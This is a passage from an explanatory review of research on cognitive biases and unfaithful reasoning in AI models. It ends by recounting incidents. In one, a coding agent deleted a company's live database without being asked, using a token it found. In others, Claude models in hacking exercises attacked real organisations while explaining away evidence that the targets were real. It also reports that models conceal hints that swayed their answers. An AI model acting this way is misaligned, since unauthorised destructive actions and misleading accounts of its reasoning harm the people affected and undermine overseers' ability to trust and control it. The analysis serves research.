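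| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing project because they have invested in it | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Give a loss more weight than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

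With only five scenarios per bias, these intervals are less secure than they look. Under a stricter test, which treats each scenario as one observation and corrects for testing six biases, only anchoring (p = .037) and the reversed framing effect (p = .010) are reliable. In every model, the results for escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion leaned in the opposite direction to the human bias, and Kraishan argues that sampling of scenarios alone would not produce such agreement. But all seven models answered the same scenarios, so a few odd scenarios, or a mistake in the benchmark about the expected direction, could make every model lean the same way.

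The loss-aversion scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who simply maximised expected value would also get a strongly negative score on those scenarios. If so, the supposedly irrelevant feature matters to a rational decision-maker, and the negative score may reflect good judgement. Loss aversion contributes more to the overall magnitude than any other bias, so when reasoning models are compared, one that got better at calculating expected value could appear more biased.

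The anchoring result doesn't have that problem. Anchoring appeared in every model, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20, and was as strong with the longest thinking observed as with no thinking. On an 11-point scale, the average score of 0.163 is a shift of about one and a half options.

Kraishan also tried to reduce anchoring by instructing the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). With five scenarios, a test that only counts how many improved cannot give a p-value below .063, so the experiment was too small to settle whether the instruction works. The instruction is easy to add and worth testing on more scenarios, but even if the reduction is real, most of the anchoring remains.

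Kraishan's models date from 2025, and none of them is among the strongest of 2026.

### Famous puzzles in disguise

Avena and colleagues repeated the classic tests on the latest commercial systems and no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported. They mention this only in passing, but their main experiment helps to explain it.

Models from eight companies attempted 50 standard probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones, each model with and without a chain of thought. They averaged 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, although most of the counterintuitive ones need only elementary mathematics. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with thinking, reached 84% on the counterintuitive exercises. The scores don't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer, so part of the gap may exist because the counterintuitive exercises were harder in some other way.

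The models solved most famous paradoxes almost perfectly. When Avena and colleagues kept the structure of a paradox but changed its story, performance fell by more than 20% on average. One of the altered puzzles was a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference.

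In the variant, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, whose owner will pay a fortune for it. The host doesn't know it is special and opens a door with a sheep at random from those the contestant did not pick. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. Imagine 600 games:

- In 200, the contestant picked the special sheep, so the host must reveal the ordinary one.
- In 200, the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, so the host must reveal the special one. These games don't fit the story.
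- In 200, the contestant picked the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 100 of them.

That leaves 300 games that fit. In 200 of them the special sheep is behind the door the contestant already has, so staying wins two times in three. Several models still gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human and artificial cognition, describes a similar result for the "Linda problem". People who read about a politically active woman named Linda often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4 avoided this mistake on the original problem, but its performance dropped significantly when Jiang and colleagues changed Linda's name to Bob and kept the logic the same.

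So familiarity explains part of the improvement on classic tests, and a lender whose cases look different from those tests could not rely on a good score. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the models still solved many of the disguised puzzles. The estimate of its effect is rough. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the disguise, which would make the effect look too small. An unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow for other reasons, which would make the effect look too large.

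A chain of thought clearly helped on the counterintuitive problems. This is consistent with Kraishan's result because the tasks differ. A model that lists the possible games, as above, can find the right answer even if its first guess was wrong. A rough estimate of next year's sales can't be worked out that way, and more thinking may only add reasons for a figure close to the anchor.

The advantage also disappeared when the prompt included a wrong suggestion. Avena and colleagues added a line saying that the user thought the answer was a certain incorrect number, chosen to match a typical human mistake. Performance fell by 11% with the number alone, by 7% when they added a faulty argument they had written themselves, and by 34% when the faulty argument came from another model. Every model did worse, and chain-of-thought reasoning did not clearly help. A suggested answer works partly like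 an anchor, though a model's tendency to agree with users may also contribute.

### Choosing to do nothing

Moral choice is one of the few areas where AI systems have been compared directly with people. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that language models had a stronger omission bias than human participants. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that the finding comes from 13 pairs of vignettes and only a few model families.

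Lee and colleagues used the same method on 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and the question is whether to say so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to object. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will give the opposite answers. A model that answers no to both chooses inaction even though the outcomes are opposite, which counts as omission bias.

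The rate among the eight main models ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. In three families, the larger model had the lower rate. For example, Llama 3.1's rate was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. Five other models ranged from 6% to 25%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected cases on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. On a random sample from the larger pool, the average was 17%, compared with 30% on the selected cases.

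They also compared ways of making the models reason. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

| What the prompt asked for | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate answer | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| A moral principle, then an answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| An answer, the case against it, then a final answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
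| An answer, the same case with the default reversed, then a final answer | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved omission bias, but about half of that reduction came from models switching to acting both times, which is also inconsistent. Prompts that asked for an answer before the reasoning made the bias worse, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the later reasoning may rationalise the first answer. The order of steps therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text. Results varied by model, though, and stating a principle first raised the small Llama model's rate of omission bias from 49% to 90%.

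Some of this may not be omission bias. Inaction always corresponds to the answer "no" in these dilemmas, so a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would get the same score. Small details of presentation can also change a model's moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change those choices, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand.

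### When a model has to search

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests newer and stronger models as search agents. The ten models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xiao and Yu wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that the models could not answer from memory. They gave each agent one tool to search a collection and another to open a document, and told every agent to think step by step.

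In the anchoring test, only the order of the search results changed. In one collection, some documents name Ines Ashdown as the director of a symposium and others wrongly name Maren Morrow. Putting a document with the wrong name first made agents more likely to give that name, by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and about 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. When the models received all the evidence at once, the order made no detectable difference to nine of them.

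The limit of three tool calls probably explains some of that contrast. An agent that searches once and opens both documents has one source for each name and no calls left, whereas the full evidence in this example has three sources for the right name and two for the wrong one. When the evidence is tied, following the order of the results is an easy way to choose. Still, this systematically favours whatever came first, and agents often have to decide before they have read everything. It is also anchoring in a looser sense than Kraishan's, since no number is involved.

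Another experiment found behavior resembling the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. Xiao and Yu gave each agent a record of ten earlier steps that followed either a false trail or harmless, irrelevant documents. After the false trail, agents were less likely to switch to a productive line of search, by 15 points for Opus 5, 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64 for an older Qwen model. Eight of the nine models tested showed the effect.

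This matches the human tendency, whereas Kraishan's models leaned slightly away from escalation of commitment. Perhaps a model can recognise a sunk cost in a story about a manager and still be influenced by its own unfinished work. But the resemblance to people has limits. One classic explanation of human escalation is that people feel responsible for the failing course of action, yet Xiao and Yu found no difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and agents told that another assistant had done it.

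In the test for confirmation bias, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mostly because it found the opposing evidence far less often. When it did open that evidence, it never repeated the user's mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the evidence as often as it did without the suggestion but still got more answers wrong. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Opus 5 or two of the Sonnet models.

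The search tool contributed to this because it matched keywords, so a query with the wrong name tended to return documents about the wrong person. A model that trusted the user would also behave much like one with confirmation bias. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer helped several models, but MiniMax M2.5, when given it, opened more of the opposing evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate.

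### Shared vulnerability, different direction

Tremblay and colleagues reviewed 363 articles and argue that human and machine cognition are more alike than people usually assume. Both rely on statistical patterns and approximation, and both are prone to bias. They describe work by Nguyen in which high or low starting numbers shifted financial forecasts by GPT-4 and Claude, and instructions and structured reasoning did little to reduce the effect. They suggest that biases may arise from the architecture of learning systems in general, and not only from the limits of a biological brain.

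The evidence on anchoring fits that view well. Anchoring appears in people and in models from several companies, and a moderate amount of extra thinking did not remove it in Kraishan's test. For the other biases, whether the evidence fits depends on what "shared" means. The reversed effects support the claim if "shared" means only that irrelevant features can change an answer, because a model with a strongly negative framing score is very sensitive to wording. But the reversed framing effect is evidence against the claim if "shared" means that people and models make the same mistakes. Tremblay and colleagues' literature search ended in July 2025, before Kraishan's results or those on search agents.

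The Linda problem also points to a difference that research on human biases would not have predicted. People often fail the famous version, while GPT-4 passed it but did worse when the name was changed, even though the name doesn't affect the logic.

An audit that checks only for the human framing effect can miss a system that errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a lender's program approves fewer loans when told that 90% of similar borrowers repay than when told that 10% default. People usually do the reverse and favour the option that is described positively. The audit would pass the program, even though the wording affected who got a loan.

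## Do AI systems justify answers they have already settled on?

Language models sometimes justify answers they have already settled on, and so do people. The estate agents who credited their knowledge of the market rather than the list price may well have been sincere. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. People can fail to notice something that influenced them, or notice it without realising that it had any influence. If so, an agent who explains her valuation can't directly observe what caused it, so she gives a plausible reason, which may be wrong.

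Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, recorded people giving reasons that could not have been the real ones. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive. In some rounds the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures, leaving participants with the face they had rejected. People missed these swaps and explained why they had preferred that face. According to the British Psychological Society's BPS Research Digest, these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for faces people had really chosen. But an independent group had rated the two faces as equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. Little depended on the choice, and people may explain more important decisions more accurately.

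The swap works as a test because the experimenter knows what the participant chose. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by planting a cause for an answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

As in the tests for bias, a model answers each multiple-choice question with and without a cue, in this case a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought, one that reflects what produced the answer, should then mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that their cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert, and that models followed the cues without mentioning them.

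Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose developers publish their parameters. The models answered 498 questions, and hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

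| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% |

The average was 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Models acknowledged the illicit-looking hints most often and the social ones least often. This is a problem for anyone hoping to catch ordinary errors of judgement by reading the reasoning, because in everyday work people are swayed by things like an expert's opinion or their own earlier answer.

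The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. For the professor hint, the rate was 54% when measured by the judge and 97% when measured by a second method that began with a keyword search. Many chains of thought apparently mention the professor but then give reasons as if his opinion had made no difference. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so an answer that changed to the hinted option by chance would count as a hidden influence. Settings that make a model's output more repeatable should have kept such cases rare.

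The final answer a user sees may reveal even less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts but in only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up on the same 12 models, reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55% of cases. Young calls this systematic suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt asked the model to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced it. Still, the paragraph that the lender's program prints under each valuation is a final answer of this kind.

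*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that every explanation leaves things out, so a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to look for considerations in favour of one option, and those considerations might then actually decide the answer. The stated reasoning would be incomplete but genuine. Someone relying on that reasoning would still want to know about the hint, because the model would have given a different answer without it.

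### Ordinary questions, asked both ways round

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers. One pair concerned the Ajay River, which is in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, which contradicts its reasoning on the first question, though either argument looks reasonable alone.

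The full test had 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers leaned towards yes or towards no across that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking.

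That last figure and Chen's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves out three hints in four can both be true, because the two percentages have different denominators. Chen's team counted only answers that a hint had changed. Arcuschin's team counted all pairs, and on most of them the model had no strong leaning to disclose. A model could produce both results if it were seldom swayed on plain factual questions but rarely mentioned the influence when it was.

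Some of these contradictions may come from inconsistent recall rather than rationalisation. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models), the model changed its facts but not its argument, for example by giving the same film two release dates. Perhaps the wording of a question affects which date the model recalls. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs in the models' internal activity that they leaned towards an answer before the reasoning began, though the researchers don't claim to have proved the direction of causation.

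More thinking did not reliably help. When the researchers raised Claude's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful pairs went up slightly. The share of questions on which the model failed at least once to give a definite answer fell from 27% to 6.5%, but for some questions it used the extra space to make up reasons for answering yes or no.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning

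Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for an answer already present before they wrote anything. They studied five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each question had two possible answers and belonged to one of four tasks, which were to spot anachronisms (a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), put objects in order from clues, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

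Each prompt ended with the words "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They used 500 questions per task to build a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. They averaged the activity on questions that the model went on to answer yes, averaged it on those it went on to answer no, and subtracted:

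w = (average activity before a "yes") − (average activity before a "no").

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activity. For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between the activity and w, so a high score predicts a yes.

The researchers measured the probe's success by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model will answer yes than to a randomly chosen question that it will answer no. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models for each task, along with the effects of removing or replacing the written reasoning.

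| Task | AUC of the probe | Average gain in accuracy from written reasoning | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers that changed when faulty reasoning replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

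On questions about social acceptability and anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy. On logical deduction, the probe was much less accurate and writing out the reasoning helped, as one would expect if the model works out the answer while it writes. On sport questions, the probe usually predicted the answer, but reasoning still raised accuracy by nine points, so it can help even when the model already leans toward an answer.

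"Settled" is also a little too strong for these early answers. On anachronisms, the models could usually reach the answer without their reasoning, but when the researchers replaced that reasoning with faulty reasoning, the models usually followed it. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as formed early but still open to revision.

### A footballer becomes a basketball player

A probe might predict the answer from a side effect that plays no part in producing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues changed the model's activity directly, adding a multiple of w at every token as it wrote to push it towards the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to w. Strong random pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers, but this would also happen if the model were too disrupted to reason and was guessing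 between two options. The difference between the two kinds of push was largest in the two largest models.

In one of the flipped answers, the model made up a fact that supported its conclusion, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. The model was asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Left alone, it stated a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

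In other cases the model stated the facts correctly, but its conclusion didn't follow from them. In one puzzle, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the model had to judge whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. The model repeated this fact, then answered that the statement was implausible.

Many of the flipped answers were messier than either example. In a random sample of 200, a language-model judge found 47 cases of confabulation and 40 where the conclusion did not follow from true premises. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them. The judge labelled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because the answers were wrong. The share of muddled answers grew as the push got stronger, so some of them probably came from damage to the model rather than from justifying a settled answer.

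There are two other possible explanations for the flips. The push was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may simply have made the word "yes" more likely at that point. This can't fully explain the results, because the push also changed the reasoning, as in the Messi case. Or the push may have changed the reasoning, which then led to a different answer in the normal way. This doesn't fit the limes case, where the reasoning stayed correct. A mixture of the two could still produce both kinds of case. Cox and colleagues conclude that the direction w has a causal effect on the answer, but they leave open whether the push altered an early commitment or acted later.

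They also tried the method on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and got much weaker results. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing along w flipped hardly more answers than a random push. The researchers suspect that a reasoning model works out most of its answers in the chain of thought. Arcuschin's finding that reasoning models had some of the lowest rates supports this.

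### Agreeing with a hint and giving in to it

Suppose an AI system values a house for a lender at exactly the list price. Either the list price influenced the estimate, or the house happens to be worth that much. The system's explanation could be word for word the same in both cases, so the lender could not tell from reading it which had happened.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to separate such cases by looking at models' internal activity. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. They then discarded every case in which the reasoning openly mentioned the hint, and trained probes to recognise the motivated cases among the rest.

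Before the model had written anything, these probes predicted which cases would turn out to be motivated. Their AUC was 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but far from dependable. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned answers, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought and had information about how the hints worked. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and a stronger language model might have caught more. Still, the models' activity held information about the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano did not find in the text.

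Another type of probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen-3-8B in thinking mode, one such probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95% by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, even when the text never refers to it.

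The most effective hint showed the model an answer it had supposedly already given and told it to explain its reasoning before giving a final answer. This comes close to asking for a rationalisation. Lee and colleagues found something similar in moral dilemmas, where prompts that asked for an answer before the reasoning made omission bias worse.

### Strong first guesses

A model can also lean towards an answer because of what it already believes. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the probability that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave each option before they reasoned. They treated these probabilities as the model's initial belief, which they counted as strong if most of the probability was on one option.

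Their detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on the answer it favoured and did less to rule out the others. It also tended to keep its first answer, right or wrong, so reasoning helped least when it was confident and wrong. Across all the common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 71% to 69% when it reasoned first. On algebra problems, where it had little basis for an answer before working through the steps, accuracy rose from 22% to 34%.

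These are correlations, and easy questions would produce some of them without any bias, since models tend to answer such questions both confidently and briefly. Wan and colleagues tested the cause more directly by giving one model reasoning that another had written. They chose cases where the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question and contradicted the receiving model's first answer. On the common-sense questions, OLMo2-7B switched to the answer that Mistral's reasoning supported 78% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 50% of the time when its belief was strong. When Mistral was given OLMo2-7B's reasoning, the figures were 83% and 51%.

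Keeping a strong belief after reading an argument against it can be reasonable. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer has odds of 19 to 1. If they then read an argument that is four times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong as when it is right, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 4.75 to 1, so they should still be 83% sure. The mistake is to let the belief shape an argument and then count that argument as fresh support for the belief. If a model writes three reasons for an answer because it was the model's first guess, those reasons are not new evidence about whether the answer is correct.

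On confirmation bias, the models Kraishan tested leaned slightly in the opposite direction from humans, but those tests involved decisions in business scenarios. Wan and colleagues instead measured how a model treats its own first answer, and they used small, older models.

### When settling early does harm

Lanham and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. A teacher who knows that 17 times 3 is 51 can write out the working for a pupil, and every line will be a genuine reason to believe the result. Cox and colleagues add that settling early saves effort. A model that starts with the right answer and makes a mistake halfway through its reasoning may even do better to ignore the mistake and return to its first answer.

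So the habit does little harm when the first answer is usually right, or when the reader can check each step. It is a problem when the first answer is wrong and the written case is all the reader has to go on. How much a persuasive case should reassure anyone depends on how often the model can write one for a wrong answer:

odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before × (chance of a persuasive case if right ÷ chance of a persuasive case if wrong).

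Suppose 90% of a program's valuations are sound, and it writes a persuasive explanation for 95% of those. If it can write one for only 20% of its bad valuations, because its reasoning for them tends to fail, a persuasive explanation should raise the reader's confidence in a valuation from 90% to about 98%. If it can write one for 80% of its bad valuations, confidence should rise only to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a program's skill at justifying bad valuations can make its explanations nearly useless as evidence, and a reader who doesn't know this will trust them too much.

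An AI system can give a correct answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, a competition problem that asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for n = 1, tried a single example for n = 2, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n greater than 1. Its answer, n = 1, was correct. But when the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it identified the step as invalid. The error wouldn't affect someone who needed only the number, but it would leave an engineer who relied on the proof without a valid one.

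Anchoring could be a common source of wrong first guesses. A list price might shift a model's estimate as soon as the model reads the prompt, and the model might then use its reasoning to justify that estimate. This would explain why longer thinking did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's test. But neither Kraishan nor Cox and colleagues tested whether the anchored estimate is present before the reasoning starts.

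An agent may start with a wrong guess about its own situation. If it mistakes a real computer system for a practice target, it could then explain away signs that the system is real.

Invented facts like Messi's basketball career are easier to catch than a one-sided selection of true ones. The lender's program could accurately describe the new roof and the good school, leave out the damp, and arrive at the list price every time. Checking each statement would reveal no error, but giving the program the same house with a different list price would show that its valuation follows the list price.

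## What happens when an agent acts on an assumption it has not checked?

Acting on an unchecked assumption often causes no problems, because plausible assumptions are often right. The failures follow a pattern in which the agent lacks a fact it needs, fills the gap with a plausible guess, and acts as though the guess were established. If evidence against the guess turns up later, the agent overlooks it or explains it away.

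Guessing isn't always a mistake. If p is the chance that a guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a check that would reveal the error, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose an agent's guesses are right 99% of the time and a check costs 10 cents. If a wrong guess costs a dollar to fix, guessing loses one cent on average, so checking wastes money. If a wrong guess destroys records worth $50,000, guessing loses $500 on average. The guess may look equally plausible in both cases, so a habit of guessing that works well for small edits can be very bad for deletions.

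### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume held the live data and its backups, and by Crane's account the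 deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but later statements from PocketOS and Railway contradict this. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out about the loss. The chief executive gave ABC News a similar account. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The incident therefore seems to have caused a chaotic weekend but no permanent data loss.

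The agent wrongly assumed that a deletion made while working on staging would affect only staging. The guess was plausible, because Railway offers separate environments so that an action in one doesn't affect another, as Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent could have looked up whether the two environments shared the volume, or asked Crane.

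Three design faults, all of them human, made the wrong guess so costly:

- **Broad access.** Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.
- **No confirmation or delay.** Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours. The older route that the agent used carried it out at once.
- **Backups stored with the data.** The ordinary backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared along with the database.

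Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make that choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

The people involved had made unchecked assumptions too. Crane assumed that a token made for domains could only change domains. He also relied on the backups, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes them. When he reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The agent's guess was the last of these assumptions, and checking almost any of them would have prevented or shortened the outage.

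### Told there was no internet

A wrong assumption can also last for hours. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. They were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not where they could look for the secret. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, the models did have internet access.

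Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. The three models involved responded quite differently to evidence that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs, all against a company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised in all four that the company was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise.

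Claude Mythos 5 recognized early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called that "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that everything was simulated, and published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. When security scanners began to install the software, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

An internal research model also mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Later in its run, it identified one of them as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

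In July, Anthropic described all this as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that account. The company had found a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. It now judged that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

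### Evidence that could not count

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. For the research model, in the period when it was investigating the question, the figures were 66% and 31%.

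Part of this gap may be justified, because the fresh copies had not gone through a run that began with an assurance that there was no internet. A model that trusts such an assurance should need more evidence to change its mind. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds are 99 to 128, and it should conclude that the internet is probably real. But if it reasons each time that a good simulation would look exactly like this, it treats every sign as equally likely either way, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many it sees.

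The model's assumption was partly defensible, because security exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a realistic target proves little. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 steps without systematically testing whether the internet was real. The research model did run tests and still drew the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic replayed that part of its run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

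In other replays, the researchers tested how much each assumption mattered by restarting a run partway through, editing what the model had seen, and recording what it did next.

| Model | What it assumed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
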